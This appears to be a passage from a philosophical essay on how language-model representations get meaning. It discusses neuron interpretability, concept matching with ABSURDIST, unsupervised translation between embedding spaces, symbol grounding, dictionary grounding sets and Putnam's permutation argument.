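Several studies from 2026 suggest that many individual neurons can be interpreted. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that apparent mixtures often arise because a neuron extends, step by step, the range of things it responds to. One neuron first detected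 the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different Qwen model and found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some are mixed. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step increased the Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

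*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These results don't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But if a model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to process a single word, definitions built from readable neurons won't be short.

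What counts as one job is also partly a matter of choice, as both Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. It mixes two unrelated subjects if we judge it by what activates it, but it has one job, adding "John", if we judge it by its output. But the program and the Gospel's author share only a name, so the neuron contributes something closer to a word than to a concept.

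Holists can draw on Cammarata's work on image models. A smaller network may have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. What a neuron covers therefore depends partly on which other neurons the network has, much as *mouton* covers both the sheep and its meat because French has no separate word for the meat. An atomist can reply that this explains only how the neuron came to respond to cars, and that the neuron could still represent cars without its neighbours.

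Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects neurons to be largely free of superposition but thinks the shared space where word vectors sit does mix features, because the need to compress them is much greater there. So the claim that dimensions lack meanings may still be right for word vectors, even if it is wrong for neurons.

### Where a feature's content comes from

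A readable label isn't enough to show that a feature has content. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent signs of brain activity. They had run so many statistical tests that some gave positive results by chance.

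Changing a feature and observing what happens is a better test. In work published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers assembled ten groups of features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer to a given question. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed related to blue, but closer inspection showed differences between them. Experiments like this show what a feature does in the network, but they don't yet explain why that makes the feature about blue.

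If a feature such as *royal* gives "king" its meaning, Fodor and Lepore's question arises again, because *royal* then needs a content of its own and we have to ask where that comes from. If *royal* is only a pattern in the relations between words, like the direction in which towns get colder on the map, it doesn't need a prior content and there is no regress. Grindrod can accept this second view without giving up holism, but the features then can't connect the network to actual kings, because their content comes from the network.

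Someone who wants features to have content independently could use Fodor's own theory and say that a feature means salt because salt causes it to activate. But in a model trained only on text, the immediate cause of the activation is writing about salt. On the simplest version of the theory, the feature would then mean something like "text that mentions salt". The feature's effects don't help either, because they are changes in which words the model is likely to produce. The feature's most direct connections are with the word "salt" and the words around it, so it can't explain what connects that word with salt.

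## Matching experiments: finding the same concept in two systems from relations alone

Fodor rejected appeals to similar concepts as circular. He thought two people share a concept only if they have exactly the same one, which holists can't easily guarantee.

In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (2002), Goldstone and Rogosky suggest that people's concepts need to correspond but don't need to be identical. Suppose Joan believes that mushrooms grow from spores and John believes that they grow from seeds. Their concepts of a mushroom differ, but they correspond if each has the same place among its owner's other concepts. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator is similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but they don't correspond, because John's concept of a crocodile is even more similar to Joan's.

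Correspondence can replace identity for some of Fodor's purposes. Two concepts either correspond or they don't, so we can say that Joan and John disagree about the same thing. Correspondence also avoids the circularity, as Grindrod and colleagues' comparisons of neighbours do. But whether two concepts correspond depends on which other concepts people have. If John had never heard of crocodiles, his concept of an alligator might well correspond to Joan's concept of a crocodile. Fodor could therefore object that corresponding concepts need not have the same content. Goldstone and Rogosky accept this, and think correspondence is enough to explain why people feel they are talking about the same thing.

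### How ABSURDIST works

Goldstone and Rogosky's program, ABSURDIST, looks for corresponding concepts using only two tables of distances. Suppose an English speaker's distances are 2 between "cat" and "dog", 5 between "dog" and "shark", and 6 between "cat" and "shark", and a German speaker has the same distances between *Katze*, *Hund* and *Hai*. The program receives the numbers without the words.

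It sets up a unit for every possible pair, which makes nine units here. Each unit has an activation between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the two items correspond, and all the activations start close to 0.5. The program then updates them over and over. A pair gains support if its two items have similar distances to other items:

support(*q*, *x*) = sum of e^(−|*d*(*q*, *r*) − *d*(*x*, *y*)|) × C(*r*, *y*), divided by (*n* − 1)

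The sum covers every other item *r* in one system and every other item *y* in the other. C(*r*, *y*) is the current activation of that pair, and *n* is the number of items in each system. The exponential is 1 if the two distances are equal and 0.37 if they differ by 1. Multiplying by C(*r*, *y*) gives more weight to a similar distance if *r* and *y* themselves seem to correspond.

A pair also receives inhibition from its rivals, the pairs that match either of its items with something else. Inhibition is the average activation of these rivals, and it pushes the program towards one-to-one matches. The two influences combine as

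net input = 0.4 × support − 0.6 × inhibition

If the net input N is positive, the activation C rises by N × (1 − C). If N is negative, C falls by |N| × C. Either way, C stays between 0 and 1.

For "cat" and *Katze*, the support in the first round is (1 + 1 + 0.02 + 0.02) × 0.5 / 2 = 0.51, and the inhibition is 0.5. The net input is about −0.10, so the activation falls to 0.45. "Cat" and *Hund* have less support, 0.36, and their activation falls to 0.42. The activation of "cat" and *Hai* also falls to 0.42. All nine activations fall at first, but those of the wrong pairs fall faster, so they inhibit the right pairs less and less. After a few more rounds, the activations of the right pairs begin to climb towards 1. In their tests, Goldstone and Rogosky ran 4,000 rounds and counted a pair as matched if its activation was above 0.55.

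The program can even separate items whose lists of distances are the same. In one test, two of five items each had distances of 187, 278, 333 and 400 to the others, though to different ones. ABSURDIST used the matches emerging for the other three items to tell these two apart, and it reliably found the correct matches.

### More items, more constraints

To measure the program's accuracy, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random in a square with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. They copied the points to make a second system, shifted each copied point slightly at random, and ran the program 1,000 times for each combination of system size and noise level.

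| Items in each system | Noise | Runs with every pair right | Chance of guessing every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | Under 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 74% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 0.3% | 92% | Under 1 in a trillion |
| 3 | 0.6% | 23% | 17% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 17% | Under 1 in a trillion |

At the lower noise level, larger systems were easier to match, even though they have many more possible wrong matches. Three points have only three distances between them, while fifteen have 105, so each point's position is more distinctive. With more noise, the program matched every item in a fifteen-item system slightly less often than in a three-item system, though still far more often than guessing would.

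The program matched 31% of individual pairs correctly with fifteen items and 0.6% noise. Goldstone and Rogosky then started one correct pair at an activation of 1 as a hint. If the hint had secured only that pair, accuracy would have risen to at most (0.31 × 14 + 1) / 15, or 35.6%. It rose well above that because each correct match helps to settle others. They conclude that a concept's relations to other concepts and its connections to something outside the system strengthen each other, and that philosophers have been wrong to treat them as competing.

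These tests were easy in one important respect, because the second system was a noisy copy of the first. If the noise is a percentage of the square's width, 0.3% noise typically moved a point by about three thousandths of that width along each axis. Two people's concepts surely differ by more than that. People may also lack counterparts for some of each other's concepts. Goldstone and Rogosky imagine that only Joan has a concept of truffles and only John has a concept of morels. When they simulated such a case, the program correctly left the items without counterparts unmatched, but those items had quite different distances to the rest. Truffles and morels are both edible fungi, so a program might well pair them.

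*ABSURDIST II* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2004) extended the program from a single measure of distance to several kinds of relation between concepts. *Connecting concepts to the world and each other* (Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky, 2005) applied the program to dictionary translation, analogies and object recognition.

### Translating words without a dictionary

Two natural languages provide a harder test because neither is a copy of the other. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word vectors form similar arrangements in different languages. They used 5,000 known translations to learn a mapping from one language's vector space to another's. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues learned such a mapping without any known translations.

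They started with separate word vectors for each language, trained on that language's Wikipedia, and looked for a rotation that would align the two sets. They trained a network to distinguish rotated Spanish vectors from English ones, while adjusting the rotation to make it fail. This gave a rough alignment. They then collected pairs of common Spanish and English words that were each other's nearest neighbours, treated these pairs as a small dictionary, and used the Procrustes method to find the rotation that fitted them best.

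One obstacle was that some words, called hubs, lie close to a great many others and turn up as the translation of far too many words. Conneau and colleagues corrected for this by replacing the cosine with

score(*x*, *y*) = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)

where *r* is a word's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A word in a crowded region has a high *r*, so its scores go down.

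For each of 1,500 test words, the program had to pick a correct translation from 200,000 candidates. The table compares its accuracy with that of a version that received a 5,000-word dictionary:

| | Without a dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| English to German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| English to Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| English to Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
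| English to Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

Even 32.5% is far too high to be luck, so relations within each language must contain much information about which words correspond, at least when both sets of vectors come from encyclopedias. Accuracy from English to Italian was 66.2% with vectors from Wikipedia but only 45.1% with vectors from other web pages. Conneau and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the texts, and suggested that Wikipedias in different languages have similar patterns of co-occurrence.

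### Where word matching fails

*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) found that the method fails for some language pairs. Its accuracy was 82% from English to Spanish and 45% from English to Hungarian, but less than 0.1% from English to Estonian, Finnish or Greek. It matched Estonian with Finnish, a related language, at 30% accuracy. When the program used words spelled identically in both languages as a hint, accuracy from English rose to 31% for Estonian, 28% for Finnish and 43% for Greek.

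The method could also fail for English and Spanish. Accuracy fell from 82% to zero when the English vectors came from a program that predicts the words around a given word, and the Spanish vectors from one that predicts a word from the words around it. Accuracy was also close to zero when the two languages' texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents.

These failures matter more to the holist than the ones with Finnish, because they suggest that a word's relations depend heavily on what a text is about and on the method used to turn it into vectors. A nurse and a member of parliament can talk to each other, partly because they use the same word forms and can point at things. Without that help, a program that knew only how each of them uses words might be unable to match their vocabularies.

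Matching two systems is much more reliable when a few matches are known in advance. In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) tested 15 languages in all 210 combinations of source and target. They used a more robust method, which begins by comparing each word's sorted list of similarities. For example, *zwei* should be about as similar to *drei* and *Katze* as "two" is to "three" and "cat". Without known translations, the method still scored at or near zero for 87 combinations. With 500 to 1,000 known translations to start from, it never failed, and it did better every time than it had without them. Goldstone and Rogosky had found the same effect on a small scale in artificial systems.

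Researchers disagreed about why matching fails. If languages divide up the world differently, as Saussure thought, some words have no exact counterpart. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, mostly blame the data. Languages unlike English often have small Wikipedias, so their vectors are poor. When they trained Spanish vectors on a similarly small sample, Spanish was as hard to align with English as Quechua was. Using comparable texts and removing grammatical endings cut the gap between Spanish and Basque from 0.291 to 0.129 on their accuracy scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They think real differences between languages also play a part.

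A mismatch between the texts could explain the apparent counterexample in Finnish, where Søgaard and colleagues still got zero after training on 1.7 billion words. The Finnish text came from the web, while the English text was apparently still Wikipedia.

The number of dimensions also affects accuracy. When Søgaard and colleagues cut the vectors from 300 numbers to 40, accuracy rose from almost nothing to 14% for Estonian, 15% for Finnish and 24% for Greek, but fell from 82% to 50% for Spanish. They suspect that the longer vectors contained peculiarities of each language. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, used a method based on reducing dimensions and reached between 14% and 56% accuracy for English paired with Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai. The differential view can ignore what each dimension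 means, but the number of dimensions affects which relations are available for matching.

### Matching words with images

When a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, the word could mean the rabbit, its ears or the colour of its fur. Quine used this example to show that a single act of pointing leaves a word's meaning largely open. Roads and Love (2019) asked in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* whether a learner could match words to objects by aligning the whole system of words with the whole system of sights, without ever meeting a word and its object together. Things that occur together in the world, such as foxes and rabbits, also tend to be mentioned together, so the two systems should have similar structures.

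For words, they used vectors trained on 840 billion words and symbols of web text. For images, they took about nine million photographs labelled with the things in them, and treated two labels on the same photograph like two words in the same passage. They did the same with about two million labelled sound clips. They then paired words with image labels in many different ways, some more accurate than others, and scored each pairing by the correlation between the similarities among the words and the similarities among their paired image labels.

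With 300 concepts, more accurate pairings nearly always had higher scores. The correlation between accuracy and score was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for 100 concepts, 0.67 for 30 and 0.16 for 10. This agrees with what Goldstone and Rogosky found at low noise. With ten concepts, about half of the wrong pairings scored higher than the right one. Adding sounds as a third system helped, and so did choosing words that children learn early, which had more distinctive relations than words chosen at random.

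The score fell much more for large mistakes than for small ones. Swapping two items from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31% on average, while swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by only 0.16%. So relations identify a word's group more reliably than the particular word.

Roads and Love showed that relations contain the information needed to match words with images, but not how a learner could find the match. The number of possible pairings of 300 words with 300 images has more than 600 digits, and they had no method for searching them. Most of their image data consisted of labels. Someone, or a program trained to do so, had already decided that a photograph showed a rabbit and not fur or grass, and making that decision is a large part of Quine's problem. The match with text was still fairly good when they used a network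 that had learned from pixels without labels. But they represented each concept with one photograph from a collection that people had sorted into categories, so the learner still didn't have to work out what the categories were.

### Do models converge?

If text and images have similar structures, networks trained on them might become more alike as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They found that as vision and language models grow, the distances between items in a vision model become more like the distances between the same items in a language model. They proposed that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality.

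A working translator between models would be stronger evidence than a rising similarity score. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built one, called vec2vec, for models that turn a whole passage of text into a single vector. They trained it on a million passages for each of two models, with no passage in common. It converts vectors from either model into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Training imposes several requirements:

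- The converted vectors should be indistinguishable from genuine ones.
- Converting a vector there and back should return the original.
- The relations between pairs of passages should stay the same.

For one pair of models, dropping the requirement to preserve relations reduced accuracy from 91% to zero. Dropping the requirement about converting there and back also reduced it to zero, so preserving relations was necessary but not enough.

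In the main test, vec2vec converted a passage's vector and then looked for the nearest of 8,192 vectors in the other model's space. For models built on different base networks, it found the right passage between 82% and 100% of the time. (Models built on the same base network hardly needed translating, since their unconverted vectors already gave at least 99% accuracy.) Methods that directly matched the two sets of 8,192 vectors got almost nothing right when the base networks differed, even though both sets came from the same passages. One of these methods relied on distances within each set, much like ABSURDIST. So vec2vec succeeded because it learned a general rule from very many passages. With only 10,000 passages from one of the models, its accuracy was 1%.

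The translator was also unreliable. With unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for models with different base networks, and from 0% to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, which was trained partly on images. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task.

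In 2026 several papers questioned how much convergence there is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual similarity scores rise simply because models get wider or deeper. For example, comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another takes 100 comparisons if each has 10 layers and 2,500 if each has 50. The best of 2,500 scores will tend to be higher even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by calculating the scores expected after shuffling the data, and most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Vision and language models still tended to give an item the same nearest neighbours, but not at the same distances.

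*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when researchers measure similarity by counting shared neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures that survive the correction differ from the others in what they compare as well as in how local they are, so their survival doesn't necessarily mean that small-scale structure converges and large-scale structure doesn't. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) offers new evidence for the hypothesis, finding some convergence among networks that learn to predict how an environment changes, though the convergence depends on the networks' design.

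These results are mixed for the differential view. If a word's meaning lies in its exact distances from other words, a vision model and a language model don't have the same meanings even when both are very capable. A holist who compares lists of neighbours, as Grindrod and colleagues do, can find more agreement. But "dog" can have the same neighbours in two models even if it is much closer to "wolf" than to "cat" in one and about equally close to both in the other.

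It is also unclear what the models are supposed to converge on. Huh and colleagues describe a statistical model of reality, but *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this model isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. The paper also notes that Huh and colleagues assume each way of sensing the world gives every event its own distinct observation, which would give images and text the same statistics. Real images and text don't meet this assumption, since "a dog on the grass" describes many different photographs.

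### What a match can pass on

The experiments show that relations can identify counterparts if the two structures are similar enough, and uneven enough that only one pairing fits well. Large systems are often uneven enough, but whether they are similar enough depends on the languages, the texts and how the vectors were made. A few known pairs can make a match succeed where it would otherwise fail. These results give holists a substantive answer to the charge that they can't explain how two people's concepts line up.

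Matching doesn't explain what the concepts are about. Goldstone and Rogosky say their program can pair Joan's concept of a mushroom with John's without revealing what in the world either one corresponds to. They cite a stronger claim from 1991, when the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that if someone renamed every item in an enormous database of facts as G001, G002 and so on, we could work out the original names "using our knowledge of the world". Whoever works out the names already knows about dogs, for example, and matches the database to that knowledge.

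Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to test whether an attacker who stole a database of vectors could learn about the documents behind them. They translated vectors of company emails from one model's space into another's, then turned the results into text with an existing method. They used another language model to judge whether the reconstructed text revealed anything about the original, and for some pairs of models the answer was yes in as many as 80% of cases. One email about an expense report awaiting approval came out as a text about an upcoming expense statement. The attacker could learn this because the second model was already linked to English, which the attacker could read. With two unfamiliar models and no way to turn vectors into text, the same translation would have produced only another list of numbers.

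Even a match between text and image representations doesn't fully settle what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how two sets of representations vary together can't solve the disjunction problem, which Fodor's theory also faced. If a vision model responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, a good alignment with the word "horse" in a language model doesn't show whether its responses to the cows are mistakes or whether such cows are part of what it represents.

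## Formal arguments: what a complete web of relations leaves open

Suppose someone wants to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. They can look up any word, but its definition consists of more Chinese words, which they must look up in turn. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared this to riding a merry-go-round. An adult might still manage it by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world, as cryptologists have done to decipher ancient languages. A child learning Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary would have nothing to start from. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how they do so.

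Programs that match English words with Spanish ones are like the adult, because someone already understands the English, whereas the child has no second system to match with the dictionary.

Harnad's solution starts from people's ability to discriminate between horses (tell two apart and judge how alike they are) and to identify an animal as a horse and not a mule. Discriminating might take only a copy of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, but identifying takes a detector, usually a learned one, for the features that separate horses from everything people might confuse with them. A word connected to such a detector doesn't need a definition, and it can help define other words. For example, someone who could recognize horses and stripes could learn what a zebra is from a description.

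Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for language models. A model's vectors aren't arbitrary marks, because their positions reflect how people use words, but if the model is trained only on text, they still come only from words. The paper distinguishes five meanings of "grounding" and argues that this problem concerns referential grounding. Harnad's detectors are a proposal for achieving referential grounding through the senses.

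### How few words would need grounding

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) took some grounding for granted and asked how many words would need it. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, worked out the number for four English dictionaries. A toy dictionary shows the method:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| "big" | not small |
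| "small" | not big |
| "dog" | what barks |
| "bark" | what a dog does |
| "puppy" | small dog |
| "mastiff" | big dog |

We can ignore grammatical words such as "not" and "does", and draw an arrow from each remaining word in a definition to the word it defines. A grounding set is a set of words that, once known, lets a reader learn all the others by looking up definitions in the right order. "Small" and "dog" form a grounding set here, because a reader who knows them can learn "big", "bark" and "puppy", and then "mastiff".

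One word wouldn't be enough. "Big" and "small" define each other, and so do "dog" and "bark", so the reader must already know a word from each circle. In general, a grounding set has to contain at least one word from every circle of definitions, and any set that does will work. A minimal grounding set is a grounding set with as few words as possible. The toy dictionary has four, because either word from one circle can go with either word from the other.

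Finding a minimal grounding set in a real dictionary can take an enormous amount of computation. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues made the task easier by repeatedly removing every word that no remaining definition used. They called the words that were left the Kernel.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
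| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Several days of computation produced only near-optimal sets for WordNet and Merriam-Webster, so these may not be quite the smallest. In all four dictionaries, about 1.5% of the words or fewer would be enough to define the rest. Cambridge and Longman are learners' dictionaries, and their editors meant to define everything using 2,000 common words, though they didn't keep to this rule. The minimal sets for these two dictionaries are less than a quarter of that size.

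Most of each Kernel is a Core of words defined only by one another, a real example of Harnad's merry-go-round. Cambridge's Core has 2,009 words. Picard, Lord and colleagues (2013) had already noted in *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* that Core words can define one another but not the rest of the dictionary, so a reader who knew the whole Core would still need a few words from outside it to learn the rest from definitions.

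If the senses connected 373 words with what they stand for, definitions could in principle do the same for the other 24,759. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that people learn Core words earlier than other words, as one would expect if children pick up the grounding words through experience. But people also use Core words more often, and they tend to learn frequent words early. When the researchers removed the effect of frequency, the differences in the age at which people learn the words shrank considerably.

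The count also depends on simplifying each definition to an unordered set of words, each with only its most common meaning. But a reader who knows "small" can learn "big" from "not small" only by understanding "not". Definitions can also be too vague. Someone who reads that an elm is a tall tree that loses its leaves in winter still can't tell elms from beeches. So 373 is the number of words that have to be learned first, and they may not be enough. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think that almost certainly no one learns one minimal set from experience and every other word from definitions.

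The picture is a compromise between atomism and holism. Grounded words get their meaning independently, and the other words depend on them for theirs. But the graph doesn't make "dog" more basic than "bark", since a reader could start from either.

### Getting reference for every word at once

Definitions extend reference from old words to new ones. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) describes a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. If the detective suspects a couple, he can introduce "Jack" and "Jill" together, through a story about what each of them did. In both cases, the other words used must already refer to something.

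Global descriptivism, as Lewis calls it, treats the whole vocabulary in the same way, so no old words are needed. On this theory, words refer to whatever makes the things people say with them come true. It is the obvious theory for a holist who wants relations between words to fix reference, but Lewis thinks an argument of Putnam's refutes it.

Putnam, in *Realism and Reason*, and later works, argued that one can shuffle the references of words without affecting the truth of any sentence. Imagine a world that contains only Rex, a dog; Tom, a cat; and Polly, a parrot. Rex chases Tom, and Tom chases Polly. Now replace Rex with Tom, Tom with Polly, and Polly with Rex in everything that the words stand for:

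| Expression | Usual reference | Shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | Tom |
| "Tom" | Tom | Polly |
| "Polly" | Polly | Rex |
| "is a dog" | Rex | Tom |
| "is a cat" | Tom | Polly |
| "is a parrot" | Polly | Rex |
| "chases" | Rex and Tom; Tom and Polly | Tom and Polly; Polly and Rex |

"Rex is a dog" is still true, because "Rex" now stands for Tom and "is a dog" applies to Tom. "Rex chases Tom" is true because the shuffled "chases" relates Tom to Polly. "Tom chases Rex" is still false, because the shuffled "chases" doesn't relate Polly to Tom.

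The same holds for every other sentence. Write π for the shuffle, so that π(Rex) = Tom. If a name stood for *a* and a predicate applied to the set *S*, the name now stands for π(*a*) and the predicate applies to π(*S*). Since π never sends two things to the same thing,

π(*a*) is in π(*S*) exactly when *a* is in *S*

so simple sentences keep their truth values. Sentences built from them with "not" and "and" do too. "Every dog chases a cat" also keeps its truth value, because "every" and "a" still range over the same three animals. Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call this the push-through construction, and it works for a world of any size.

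Truthful people would therefore write the same books in the shuffled language as in the usual one. A distributional model would get the same counts and vectors from both. The inferences would be the same too, since "is a dog" leads to "chases a cat" in both languages. So the argument applies to inferential roles as well as to co-occurrence, and more text wouldn't help distinguish the two languages.

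One might hope to settle reference by asking which sentences would be true in other possible situations. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, describe Putnam's reply, in which the references of "cat" and "mat" vary with the situation:

| Situation | "cat" refers to | "mat" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
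| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
| No cat is on a mat | quarks | quarks |

In Putnam's shuffled language, "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same situations as in ordinary English. In a milder example from ordinary language, "Someone is buying a car" and "Someone is selling a car" are true in the same situations, although "buying" and "selling" mean different things. But "Kim is buying a car" can be true when "Kim is selling a car" is false. Putnam shuffles the whole vocabulary together, so every sentence is true in the same situations as in ordinary English.

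### Structure is easy to find

Lewis notes that the mathematician Max Newman had anticipated Putnam's argument. In 1927, the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world and nothing about its qualities. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

Two systems have the same structure if one can pair their members so that related things in one correspond to related things in the other. Newman imagines four people, A, B, C and D, where A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A. Four dots on a circle, with lines between neighbours, have the same structure. A spoon, the moon, a sneeze and Belgium also have it if we list the pairs spoon–moon, moon–sneeze, sneeze–Belgium and Belgium–spoon and count the list as a relation. So if we are told that four things stand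 in some relation with this structure, we learn only that there are four of them. Similarly, any 10,000 things can have the structure of a 10,000-word vocabulary.

It would not help Russell to reply that a mere list of pairs isn't a real relation, as Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Suppose we want one object to be related to three others. If we label it *a* and the others *α*, *β* and *γ*, the required relation holds between objects whose labels come from different alphabets, which is a real enough relation. Insisting that only important relations count would not help either, because someone who knows only structure has no way to tell which relations are important.

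This objection doesn't make distributional models trivial, because their structure comes from a definite relation between words, that of occurring near each other in text. For example, "dog" occurs near "paws" more often than "bird" does, which is a substantive fact about English. Newman accepted that claims about structure are informative when they concern a definite relation.

The objection does apply to some ways of linking words to the world. A holist might propose that "dog" stands for whatever has the same place among things as "dog" has among words. This proposal is empty until someone specifies which relation among things matters. When Roads and Love matched words with images, they used the relation of appearing in the same photographs. That gave their claim content, but they chose the relation themselves, and text alone would not have determined it.

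### A unique position is not a referent

Some words may not even have a unique position. In the toy dictionary, swapping "big" with "small" and "puppy" with "mastiff" leaves the pattern of arrows unchanged, so a reader who knew only the arrows couldn't tell "big" from "small".

Colours can have the same kind of symmetry. If red, yellow, green and blue are placed at equal intervals around a circle, with neighbours 1 unit apart, then opposite colours are √2 (about 1.41) units apart. Swapping red and green leaves all six distances the same. Philosophers have long imagined someone whose colour experiences are inverted like this, so that ripe tomatoes look to them the way grass looks to other people. This person would agree with everyone else about which colours are similar. As with Churchland's symmetrical solids, the relations can't determine which item is which.

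A richer structure may have no symmetries. Pure yellow looks lighter than pure blue, so adding a dimension for lightness means the two can't be swapped. Adding the word "tiny", defined as "very small", to the toy dictionary means "small" and "big" can't be swapped either, because "small" now appears in three definitions and "big" in only two. In a large vocabulary, "red" is linked to "blood" and "green" to "grass", so exact symmetries are probably rare.

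Every word in the enlarged toy dictionary has a unique position. "Tiny", for instance, is the only word that appears in no definition and whose own definition has just one word, if we ignore "very". Someone who knew this could find "tiny" in a copy of the dictionary with numbers in place of words, but they still wouldn't know that it had anything to do with size.

The story of Rex, Tom and Polly has no symmetries either. "Rex" has a unique position because it is the only name of something that chases without being chased, yet the shuffled references still fit every sentence. Putnam's shuffle changes what the words refer to without changing their positions in the web of relations. Removing symmetries therefore helps with matching, because no two words are then interchangeable within the web, but it does not fix reference.

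Demopoulos and Friedman describe the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1928 attempt to define every scientific concept by its place in a structure. He defined the visual field, for example, as the only class of sensations with five dimensions. Carnap built the structure from a single relation, the similarity that a person recalls between experiences. The structure is tied to experience as long as this relation keeps its ordinary meaning. But Carnap wanted definitions that used only logical terms, and replacing recalled similarity with "some relation or other" brings back Newman's objection.

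Numbers are a better case for the holist. As Button and Walsh explain, it makes no difference to arithmetic which objects the numbers are, as long as they form the right kind of series. Stewart Shapiro holds that "27" refers to a place in that series. If so, a unique position comes close to being a referent, though Button and Walsh note that we would still need to know why "27" refers to that place and not to some other abstract object. "Dog" is different because dogs have fur and weight, which a position in a structure lacks.

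### Two kinds of water

Shuffled references are so bizarre that one might suspect a trick. In Putnam's story of the planet with a different liquid in its rivers, both references are perfectly sensible. Putnam calls the planet Twin Earth and the liquid XYZ, and holds that even exact doubles, one on each planet, would be thinking about different liquids. (Exact doubles are impossible, strictly speaking, because human bodies are mostly water, but the story would work as well with a metal.)

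If people on both planets had written the same books before the discovery of chemistry, a distributional model would have the same vector for "water" on each. Adding sensory experience wouldn't distinguish the two liquids, because they look, taste and feel the same. Goldstone and Rogosky use the case to separate two meanings of "external": connected with the world through the senses, and connected with it by causes that the senses may not reveal. A robot with cameras and hands could therefore have sensorimotor grounding for "water", but its sensor data wouldn't determine which liquid the word referred to.

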